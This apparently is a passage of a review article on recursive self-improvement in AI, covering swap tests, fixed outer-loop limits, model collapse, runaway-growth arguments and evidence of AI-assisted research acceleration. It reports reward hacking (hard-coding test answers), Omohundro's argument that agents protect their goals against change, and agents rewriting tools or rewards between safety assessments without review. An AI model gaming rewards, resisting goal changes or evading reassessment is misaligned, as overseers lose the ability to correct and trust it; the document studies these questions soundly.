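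| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, identical starting point, matched budget | 4 |
| Earlier and later improver, identical starting point, no stated matching of budgets | 3 |
| Changing improver against a frozen one over a whole run | 7 |
| Something else, such as another method or a frozen evaluator | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Of the 26 papers, 23 include some related comparison, and 4 include a full swap test. The new method came out ahead in 22 of the 23. The exception is STOP, which had mixed results across language models. This pattern deserves some suspicion, since researchers seldom build a paper around a comparison that their own method loses.

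The other three full swap tests, those of MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS, favoured the later improver. Sivia's test compared its initial and trained updaters on the same skill. MASS trains its model on transcripts of the model's own highest-ranked runs. In its test, the original and once-trained models each organised work on the same tasks, and the trained model did better.

Of the four, the MASS test comes closest to measuring whether training on its own output made a model a better improver. Its grading is weak, because language models judged the results and one of the two outside judges had also generated the synthetic tasks. Results barely changed on two benchmarks scored by running code, so the trained model may have learned to produce work that language-model judges rate highly.

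Chen and colleagues used a language model to help classify the papers, and human checks showed that it made many errors. For the 26 claims, however, they adopted the judgements of a separate coder who had not seen the earlier classifications. The two sets of judgements agreed on the kind of comparison in 81 percent of cases. Half of the remaining differences over whether a comparison counted were only about whether a paper had stated equal budgets. The number of full swap tests could therefore be slightly higher or lower than four. The count excludes studies that do not use the phrase, but the results were similar in a separate set of 20 well-known works. Eight of those claim a better improver, and only STOP compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points.

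Repetition is also rare, with only 20 of the 90 studies running the full loop at least twice and testing the results outside it. A single run is not enough to tell a good improver from a lucky one. Robotics has the same gap. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that experiments with physical robots had improved the robots' behaviour and sometimes their learning procedures, but had not isolated any gain from recursion.

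For the 19 studies without a swap test of either kind, the published evidence doesn't show whether the improver got better, stayed the same, or even got worse while the system improved. SELFWRITE's five generations of weight edits leave the same uncertainty. The lack of a swap test is not evidence that the improvers failed to get better.

When researchers ran swap tests, the later improver usually won by one to a few points. These tests followed one round of updating and used tasks similar to those the improver had learned from. They are reasonable evidence that an automatic loop can produce a somewhat better improver. Showing that the gains compound would take a series of swap tests in which each new improver beats its predecessor by a growing margin. MetaRSI's five runs are the closest to such a series, but their gains shrank each time.

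## What a fixed outer loop rules out

A system's gains can shrink, as MetaRSI's did, even while it gets better at improving itself, if it is limited by something it cannot change. Developers usually fix six parts of the loop: the optimizer, the loss, the architecture, the task distribution (the range of problems the system meets in practice and testing), the reward, and the retention rule, which decides which changes stay.

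### The six parts

A system with a fixed optimizer cannot decide how an example changes its weights, so it cannot, for example, directly swap two layers. It can still steer the result by choosing the examples, their order and how often they repeat. It can also learn a second way of learning that doesn't change the weights. Kirsch and Schmidhuber point to earlier networks that ran backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients, entirely in their activations, and to others that discovered more efficient learning procedures.

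While the usual loss stays fixed, a model that writes its own training data can choose what it learns to imitate, but it cannot mark a passage as a mistake to avoid, because training on a text makes that text more probable. It can still leave the passage out, write an explanation of the mistake, or include a good passage five times so that it counts about five times as much.

The architecture limits how much the model can store. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each hold at most 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. A fixed number of layers also limits how much the model can calculate for one token, although it can spread a long calculation over many tokens by writing down the steps.

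Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that making a frozen part changeable can raise but not lower the best performance a system could reach, since the system could always restore the part's old value. He adds that the learning process itself may keep the system from reaching that performance, as it did when Cheong and colleagues' model wrote its own templates and scored lower than with a human-written prompt.

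A system with a fixed task distribution gets no feedback on tasks outside it. If a loop tests its model only on encyclopedia passages, improvement on legal contracts does not raise the model's score. The model may still get better at contracts, because some skills carry over, but it may also get worse without lowering its score.

A fixed reward stops a system from redefining success but not from finding unintended ways to score well. Suppose the reward is the share of tests a program passes. The system cannot decide that speed matters more, but it can write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Bai and colleagues had to block a shortcut of this kind in one of OPAL's tests. Schaul notes that a learner cannot correct the feedback used to correct its behaviour.

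The retention rule can block a useful sequence of changes. If it keeps a change only when the score rises immediately, the system loses any change that lowers the score by two points now but would make a ten-point gain possible later. The system can still get the gain if it proposes both changes together. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive allows such sequences because it keeps low-scoring versions.

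### Limits of principle and limits of practice

Some of these limits hold regardless of budget. No training method can fit 15 gigabytes of unrelated facts into 14 gigabytes of weights, and a reward that ignores speed gives no information about whether a program got faster. Other limits can be overcome with more time, data or skill. A fixed optimizer mostly makes some changes slow or resource-intensive, and well-chosen data can partly compensate.

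Kirsch and Schmidhuber proved that a network with fixed weights and enough memory can imitate any self-modifying network. Likewise, a fixed rule need not be a limit, since a processor can run any program that fits in its memory even though its instructions never change. In practice, fixed weights mainly limit how long learning lasts. Anything a language model learns in its activations is lost after the conversation unless the software around it saves a record.

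A system's progress therefore usually depends less on what it could compute than on which changes it can reach, how much information its feedback carries and how good its judge is.

### Gains under a ceiling

Suppose a system starts with a score of 50, the highest score it can reach is 100, and each round closes 30 percent of the remaining gap. The scores are then 65, 75.5 and 82.9, and after n rounds the score is

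100 − 50 × 0.7ⁿ

The table compares this system's gains with those of a system whose improver is twice as effective and those of a system whose ceiling rises by 5 points after each round.

| Round | Closes 30%, ceiling fixed | Closes 60%, ceiling fixed | Closes 30%, ceiling rises by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 4.8 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
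| 5 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| Long run | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The better improver reaches the ceiling sooner, and its gains shrink faster. If the ceiling rises, the gains settle at 5 points a round, because in the long run the score can't rise faster than the ceiling.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, made a general argument of this kind about coding agents that revise their own work. Let V₀ be the starting quality, B the ceiling and ηₜ the gain in round t. If every round brings some gain, then

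η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

In the first column of the table, the gains add up to 50. Quality can keep rising forever below a ceiling only if the gains shrink towards zero, because if every round gained at least some fixed amount, quality would eventually pass any ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that self-revision must level off unless the set of changes within an agent's reach keeps growing.

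They also argue that frozen weights do not prove that the set is fixed. For example, an agent stuck on a test that fails at random might write a script that runs the test in isolation. In later rounds it can check repairs that it could not check before, even though its weights have not changed. However, they assume that every model has some best result that no scaffold it builds can help it exceed. On this view, an agent's gains must eventually level off if its weights are frozen, but they may still come in jumps before then.

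The algebra is sound, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. But a ceiling on improvement and a fixed set of possible changes can each occur without the other. A program that can only add entries to a lookup table has a fixed set of changes, but it can keep improving while it has memory and useful entries to add. A test marked out of 100 forces gains to shrink even if the range of changes the system can make keeps growing. Shrinking gains on a benchmark, such as MetaRSI's, therefore do not show that the system has run out of possible changes.

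The argument also doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. A loop that gains one point a round under a ceiling of a million points could run for hundreds of thousands of rounds before it had to slow down.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also measured real agents. Two Claude models, Sonnet and the weaker Haiku 4.5, had up to four rounds to fix each of 55 software issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain in a task's best score fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for Sonnet, and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 for Haiku. But solved tasks counted as zero gain in later rounds and the remaining tasks were harder, so the gains could have shrunk even if the agents were not limited to a fixed set of changes.

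In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, the amount of code changed also fell from one saved version to the next. It fell similarly in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, so editing in general may slow down this way. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a better test, which they have not run. They would keep one model fixed, give it more and more tools, and see whether it solves tasks it previously could not.

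The ceiling for frozen weights does not apply to SEAL, because its outer loop changes the weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that forgetting may limit SEAL instead. Progress will stall once updates destroy old skills as fast as they add new ones.

### What self-written data can add

A model's own text cannot tell it anything about the world that it had no information about before. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) gives the standard argument. Let Pₜ be the weights in round t, Qₜ the data the model writes, and X the thing it is trying to learn. Then

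I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ, Qₜ; X) = I(Pₜ; X)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equality holds because the model wrote Qₜ using only its weights and random noise, so the text contains no information about X that the weights lacked. Training on the text can preserve or lose the weights' information about X, but cannot add to it.

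Suppose somebody flips a coin and seals the result in an envelope. A model can write ten thousand essays about the coin, train on them and become very confident, but its guess will still have only a 50% chance of being right. If somebody opens the envelope and marks the guess right or wrong, the model gains one bit of information. Any signal from outside the loop, such as new documents or an answer key, can add information.

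SEAL's outer loop receives little outside feedback in the passage experiment. For each of 50 passages, the script picks one of five self-edits, a choice that carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. That comes to at most 116 bits a round, about as much as 15 letters of plain text. Two rounds of this feedback raised accuracy by 7.3 points. The feedback was too small to contain instructions for writing good notes, and the passages contained none, so it must mostly have drawn out abilities the model already had.

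In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain how a model can improve without outside feedback. Models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, just as it is easier to check that 83 × 97 is 8,051 than to find the two factors. A model can therefore write many answers, pick out the best by its own judgement and train on those, which Huang and colleagues call sharpening. Sharpening adds no information, but it saves the model from searching for the answer each time.

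The simplest judgement they study is the probability the model gives to a whole answer. Suppose a model starts an answer with token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4. After A, it has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has probability 0.06. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that answer has probability 0.36. If the model always takes the most likely next token, it starts with A and misses an answer six times as likely as any that starts with A. Sampling and comparing whole answers would find the better answer, and fine-tuning could train the model to give it straight away.

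In tests with seven models on six tasks, choosing the likeliest of 50 sampled answers often beat always taking the likeliest next token. Fine-tuning some of the models on the chosen answers also improved them. The method works only if the good answer is among the samples. If the model would write it once in a thousand attempts, 50 samples contain it only about 5 percent of the time. Likelier answers must also be better ones, because fine-tuning a confidently wrong model on its likeliest answers would make it more confident in its mistakes.

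### Learning in a closed system

Schaul asks how far such a process could go in a closed system, which receives nothing from the outside world. An observer outside judges the agent, but the judgement never reaches it. Schaul argues that the agent can still master any desired capability under three conditions:

- Feedback inside the system must be informative enough, and must stay in line with what the observer wants.
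- The agent's experience must be broad enough to cover everything the observer cares about.
- The system must have enough memory and computation.

He expects memory and computation to become less of a problem as hardware improves, but treats feedback and coverage as fundamental limits. He writes that without feedback, the process is "merely one of self-modification".

His example is a system that contains an agent, a proof checker and a list of mathematical conjectures. The agent earns a reward for each new proof and may add its own intermediate conjectures to the list. In time it might prove a conjecture the observer cares about, such as the Riemann hypothesis. This is consistent with the limit on information, because the proof follows from axioms the system already has, so finding it takes computation but no new facts.

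Good feedback is much harder to get outside mathematics. Schaul wrote in 2024 that no existing way of training language models had feedback good enough for a closed system. Developers can train a model to predict people's preferences and use it as a judge inside the system, but the agent may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Schaul instead proposes many small language games, each with its own reliable scoring rule. A judge would then only have to decide which games are worth playing, and could do so after seeing their effects. But if the agent also invents the games, it is unclear what should count as a good game. The paper presents arguments but no experiments.

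SEAL's passages, questions and reference answers all come from outside, so it is not a closed system. MASS comes closer because the model's own rankings determine which transcripts it trains on, but people still supply its research tasks.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked kinds of feedback, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. They find stronger evidence of self-improvement where the feedback ranks higher. In one study in the survey, nine language models revised literary translations. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less consistently. Zhang and colleagues add that in Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, progress stops after a few rounds.

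### Model collapse and the value of real data

In closed systems, coverage tends to shrink, which is one way model collapse begins. Suppose a model mentions a rare orchid in one of every thousand documents it writes. If the next model trains only on 1,000 documents sampled from the first, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the orchid. The new model would then never learn about it, and no later generation could bring it back.

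This kind of loss can begin in the first generation, but total collapse, in which a model always produces the same output, takes far longer. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that researchers misunderstand model collapse, uses standard results to show that, in a simple model of the process, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the number of samples in each generation. Total collapse is therefore hardly a threat with training sets of realistic size.

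Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, calculated how errors build up in a simplified language model that estimates the probability of each next token. If every generation trains on n samples, a share α of them fresh real data and the rest text from the previous model, the expected squared error R follows the rule

Rₜ = R₀ + ((n − 1)/n) (1 − α)² Rₜ₋₁

The first term is new random error from the limited sample, and the second is error from the previous generation. With 1,000 samples and no fresh data, the error grows to 1,000 times its starting value. If 10 percent of the samples are fresh, it settles at about 5.2 times the starting value, and if 50 percent are fresh, at about 1.3 times.

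Keeping real data can limit model collapse, as researchers often point out, but it does not make the model better. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites several studies in which adding synthetic data to the real data, instead of replacing it, reduced the problem. Bakshi and Chakraborty show that, in their model, keeping the original data and all later synthetic data holds the error below about 2.6 times its starting value. They also prove that without new information about the real world, later training data cannot beat the best possible use of the original data.

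The theorem allows for sharpening because no developer makes the best possible use of the original data. An actual training method may still gain from a second pass over self-written text.

Fresh real data can improve a model even if it makes up a shrinking share of the total. In one of Bakshi and Chakraborty's examples, the real share falls as 1/t while the number of samples grows as t², and the error still goes to zero. By round 100, only about 1 percent of the data is real, but the amount of real data has grown a hundredfold. Developers would so need more new real data in each round than in the last.

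Two other results seem less encouraging. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. To see how this could happen, suppose the true share of "yes" answers to a question is 50 percent, but one answer in a thousand comes from a faulty source that always answers yes. The measured share will approach 50.05 percent, however much data of the same mixture is added. But this error is small, and it persists because the faulty source never improves. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's setup, the latest model generates the synthetic data, so the source's errors can shrink.

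Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, argue that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. The earlier work used an error measure that makes even completely different distributions look close when there are many possible outputs. With a stricter measure, their guarantee requires a ratio of human to synthetic data that grows faster than the square of the number of possible outputs. No real training set could meet this requirement. But they prove only that this much human data is enough, and less might be enough too.

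These calculations assume that each generation trains on whatever the previous model wrote. In SEAL, the original passage and the outside test that filters the model's text both add information. However, Marchi and colleagues note that filters can delay collapse but depend on a good verifier. A filter also does not protect content that it never tests.

### What "under developer control" means

A part can be fixed during one run and change before the next. SEAL's model could not alter its reward, but Zweiger and colleagues could have replaced the questions used to compute it between experiments. Scores can therefore keep improving across runs even if each run levels off. In the example with the ceiling of 100, the score reaches 98.6 after ten rounds. If developers then switch to a larger network that raises the ceiling to 200, the first round of the next run gains about 30 points, more than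 any earlier round.

Calling a part "under developer control" can therefore mean that the running system can't change it, or that people decide how it changes between runs. The first can be true without the second. In RSI-Opt, an agent rewrites the optimizer's playbook between runs, and in MetaRSI an agent rewrites the scheduler's rules. If an agent rewrote a reward in the same way and no person reviewed the new version, the reward would be fixed during every run, but no person would decide how it changed between runs.

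AI companies' safety rules also depend on what changes between assessments. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the companies test their models with good scaffolds but mostly schedule new assessments around training. Google DeepMind reassesses a model after a round of post-training. Anthropic reassesses after a fourfold increase in effective computation or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. An agent that rewrote its own tools between assessments could therefore gain abilities without triggering a new one. OpenAI's framework also covers agents that represent a substantial increase in capability, but someone has to judge what counts as substantial.

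Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recommend that auditors check whether a scaffold is expanding itself as well as whether the weights have changed. A similar audit of a model that writes its own training data would record who or what set each of the six parts before every run, and whether a person approved any change.

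## Which arguments about runaway self-improvement apply

Gains under a fixed ceiling must eventually shrink. Several authors have argued that each improvement in a machine could instead make the next one larger. They had in mind machines very different from a model that trains on its own notes, but each argument depends on some particular thing improving, so its premises can be checked. This section checks them against three cases: a model that writes its own training data, as in SEAL; a model that edits its own weights, as in SELFWRITE; and the AI systems that now do much of the research at the companies that train them.

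### Machines that design machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argues that such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

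Good's argument requires skill at designing machines to improve. The machine need not change its own code or weights, since it could build a successor instead. The argument therefore does not depend on what counts as self-modification.

The word "unquestionably" is the weak point in Good's argument. A better designer will build a better machine, but the next improvement may be harder to find, and the new machine may not be smart enough to find it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Even AI systems that could do all AI research on their own might not cause an explosion if good ideas became scarce quickly enough.

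### The reinvestment series

Whether gains grow depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Suppose a system improves by one unit, and the improved system can then find another 0.8 of a unit. That gain leads to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of a unit, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

The gains continue indefinitely, but the total never passes 5. If each unit of improvement instead yields 1.1 further units, each gain is larger than the last and the total has no limit.

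| Total after | Yield 0.8 | Yield 1.0 | Yield 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 improvements | 4.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 20 improvements | 4.9 | 20 | 57.3 |
| 50 improvements | 5.0 | 50 | 1,163.9 |

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same yield by themselves, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth sustains itself if the yield is high enough, at a speed set by the delay between rounds.

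Yudkowsky presents arguments for both a low yield and a yield near one. The first is that many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance. If an AI puts w units of work into improving itself and gets back only the natural logarithm of w, then 1,000 units return about 6.9. Reinvesting those gives 1,006.9 units of work, which again return about 6.9, so the process fizzles at once. The second is that the world economy has long reinvested its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially. He attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson, whom he debated on the subject in 2008.

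Yudkowsky argues that the yield could be high because an AI could use its gains to improve the machinery of its own thinking. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers, but they could not use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the algorithms that their neurons run. In his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he also argued that steady growth would be unlikely once an AI could improve itself this way, because returns would have to diminish at just the right rate to keep the yield close to one.

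Runaway arguments therefore assume that improvement extends to whatever does the improving and that the yield stays above one. The yield can change between rounds. If it starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.02 every round, the gains grow from 1 to about 1.34 by the fifth round and shrink after the sixth. For a while, this looks like the start of a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts.

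To tell which side of the line a real system falls on, researchers would need a scale on which a point gained late is worth as much as one gained early. They would also have to repeat a swap test every round, because yields change. Nobody could add people, chips or outside data in the meantime.

MetaRSI comes closest among the systems with published results. From its second run to its fifth, each gain averaged about 0.58 times the previous one. At that rate, its improvement would fizzle out, although the benchmarks' maximum scores also make gains shrink.

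### Extendible methods and rising difficulty

*The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, considers how people would build a human-level AI, because some ways of making intelligent things can't be extended to make more intelligent ones. Two parents can produce a child as intelligent as themselves, but having more children does not produce steadily more intelligent ones. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce something more intelligent. Programming and machine learning probably are extendible, since developers can refine the program or give it more computing power. If an extendible method led to human-level AI, extending it would lead to a system slightly better than people at extending the method, which could then extend it further, and so on.

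Runaway self-improvement continues only if more intelligent systems are also better at designing intelligent systems. Yudkowsky quotes Chalmers's later wording of this "proportionality thesis", which says that any increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. This corresponds to a yield of exactly one in the reinvestment series, so the gains never shrink and machines could end up far more intelligent than people. Progress would speed up only if each generation also took less time than the last.

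In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put speed at the centre:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort spent on improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a project's staff supply 9 units of effort a month and the system supplies 1. With a recalcitrance of 10, intelligence rises by one point a month. Later the system supplies 27 units, for a total of 36. If recalcitrance is still 10, the gain is 3.6 points a month. If it has risen to 60, the gain is only 0.6 points a month, less than at the start despite more than three times the effort.

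Bostrom defines the crossover as the point at which most of the effort to improve a system comes from the system itself. After that point, an explosion is likely if the system's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of improving it. This condition can fail even when a system becomes a much better researcher, because the difficulty may grow at least as fast.

### Agents that protect their goals

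Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) concerns the direction of self-improvement, not its speed. He argued that an agent with goals will usually want to improve itself, because a more capable version would achieve more of them. It will also want to keep its goals unchanged. In his example, an agent that loves books has a reason to prevent a change that would make it enjoy burning them, because its future self would destroy what it now wants to preserve. He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent whose goals refer to the goals themselves.

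The argument requires an agent that has fairly stable goals, can foresee how a modification would change its later behaviour, and judges the modification by its current goals. In theory, a Gödel machine judges modifications this way, because it adopts a new utility function only after proving that the change is useful under the old one.

### The arguments applied to the three cases

| What the argument needs | Model that writes its training data | Model that edits its weights | AI systems that do a laboratory's research |
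|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at designing machines (Good) | Skill at writing study text | Skill at small changes to one network | Largely present, though people still set directions |
| A yield above one, at the level that does the improving (Yudkowsky) | Reaches the writer's weights, yield unknown | Reaches the editor's weights, gains stopped in the fifth round | Reaches every part of training, yield disputed |
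| An extendible method (Chalmers) | Needs new text and feedback from outside | Limited by the size of the network | Developers have extended it for years, partly with more chips |
| The system's effort outgrowing the difficulty (Bostrom) | Most of the effort is the developers' | Difficulty rose quickly | Both are rising |
| Foresight about its own goals (Omohundro) | Absent | Weak | Unknown |

SEAL has one property that Yudkowsky's argument requires, since its outer loop changes the weights that write the next round's notes. But it improves one narrow skill, and better notes on encyclopedia passages do not lead to a better optimizer or a better way of choosing notes. The method extends reasonably well if developers supply more passages, questions and computing power, which in Bostrom's terms is optimization power from outside the system.

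Weight editing is the more literal kind of self-modification, but it has so far provided the weaker case for a runaway process. It looks closer to the machine these authors imagined, because the model inspects its own weights and decides what to change. However, a fixed network has limited room to improve, the largest gain in SELFWRITE came from the unedited model, and no experiment has shown that an edited model is a better editor. A future model that understood its own weights much better could change this, particularly if it could also enlarge the network.

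Neither case gives Omohundro's argument much support. To protect a goal, a model has to know which changes threaten it, and training data can have side effects that neither people nor models reliably predict. SEAL's model isn't asked to predict anything about its later behaviour. The weight editors were trying to raise mathematics scores, and even then they often had to test an edit to learn whether it helped. Researchers have not yet tested whether a model that edits its own weights would avoid changing the ones that encode its preferences.

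### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the hypothesis that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that philosophers have accepted claims about growth with too little support, and that long-lasting exponential or faster growth is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He also expects bottlenecks, physical limits on chips and energy, and disappointing returns on hardware, since exponentially more computing has often brought only steady gains in tasks such as chess.

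His most influential reason is that good ideas become harder to find. By one leading estimate, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, a fall of about 6.5 percent a year. Chips kept improving only because the industry put far more money and people into the work. In a recursive process, even small declines compound. If each round of self-improvement makes research 3 percent less productive, productivity falls to about 22 percent of its original level after 50 rounds.

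Chalmers's argument needs the proportionality thesis to hold over many generations, and Thorstad takes falling research productivity as a reason to doubt that it will. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might be low because an AI could gain a great deal by absorbing a huge store of human knowledge. Thorstad finds such gains plausible but not sufficient for a sudden leap, because humanity as a whole already has that knowledge and has made only limited progress with it.

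Defenders of the hypothesis reply that diminishing returns alone do not settle the matter, and that Thorstad's objections apply better to a sudden leap than to growth that speeds up gradually. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showed in 2023 that growth can accelerate even when returns diminish strongly, if better technology also increases research effort. In the chip industry, for example, research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4 doublings, over the same 43 years in which the capacity of chips doubled about 21 times. If those chips could have done the research in proportion to their capacity, their contribution would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the research.

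Chips could not do research, so we can't infer from the calculation whether AI systems will keep up with the rising difficulty of improving themselves. It does show that a process can run away even as productivity falls. Thorstad's demand for evidence is better justified, because in 2024 hardly anyone had measured the relevant quantities.

### An explosion in software alone

In 2025, two analyses from the research organisation Forethought tried to quantify runaway self-improvement. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would improve the software further. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

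Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. It also doubles the research workforce, but the next doubling of efficiency needs more work. If r is 1.2, the second doubling takes 5.3 months and the third takes 4.8. The total time approaches about 55 months as the doublings continue, so the formula predicts unlimited efficiency by then. If r is 0.7, the second doubling takes about 8 months and the third nearly 11, so progress slows. Real software has some limit to its efficiency, so the growth predicted for an r of 1.2 cannot continue forever.

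Eth and Davidson judged from historical data that r could well be above 1, so they considered a software explosion plausible. Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated its size in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* Working from uncertain inputs, they judged the chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year to be about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years' progress to be about 20 percent.

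The main reply is that research needs experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If thousands of AI researchers have to wait for the same chips, adding more researchers achieves little. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive.

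New algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress cut the cost of training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. In an extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capabilities stop rising once the computing used for training stops growing, however good the algorithms become. They also suggest, as a milder explanation for the pattern, that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they were building ever larger models.

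AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls only to 50.5 percent of the original, so efficiency has not quite doubled. Similarly, AI systems might improve quickly at tasks with checkable answers, including optimizing algorithms, and more slowly at work where quality is hard to judge.

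Cunningham and colleagues used the available numbers to test whether progress could accelerate without any growth in people or chips. Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency had both tripled each year, so they assumed that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, which means raising it by about 15 percent per point.

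They estimate that the actual figure is 9 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive in the spring of 2026, after about 16 points of progress since early 2025, and 16 increases of 9 percent multiply to four. In the reinvestment series, a doubling then yields about 0.6 of a further doubling, so the loop dies out without outside help. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the yield even lower. They also think each point's effect has been rising, so an average over more than a year may understate the current effect.

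In another loop, better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. With this loop included, progress could accelerate even if software improvements alone would not sustain it. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but may not cause one by itself. METR (2026), the AI evaluation group where Cunningham and one of his co-authors work, sums up the bottleneck arguments in a short note. None is overwhelming, so a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

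### Evidence of acceleration at Anthropic

The strongest evidence so far comes from an AI company's own records. METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

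The estimate rests mostly on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

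Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this information could speed up its competitors. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

The speed-up also has other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found acceleration on three of four measures of capability by April and traced it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. METR likewise thinks factors other than AI assistance contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

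Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once he allows for growth in research computing. He points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Ten times the labour alone would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, and also tripling the computing would make it about 5.8 times as fast.

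This objection matters more than the exact percentage to whether self-improvement could run away. The reinvestment series describes what a system can do with its improvements when nobody adds resources, so an acceleration that also needed many more chips may be real and still have a yield below one.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the opposite direction, from the overall speed-up back to the researchers. Capabilities also depend on training computing, which she assumes is still growing at its old rate, so doubling the overall rate of progress would take algorithmic progress two to three times as fast as before. Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy ideas run out sooner at a faster pace, so she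 estimates that labour is now sped up roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

Self-reports are weak evidence, but other indicators also point to a large effect. Anthropic reported that its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, found that if the quality of each line had stayed the same, every standard model he tried implied that researchers were more than twice as productive, although some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

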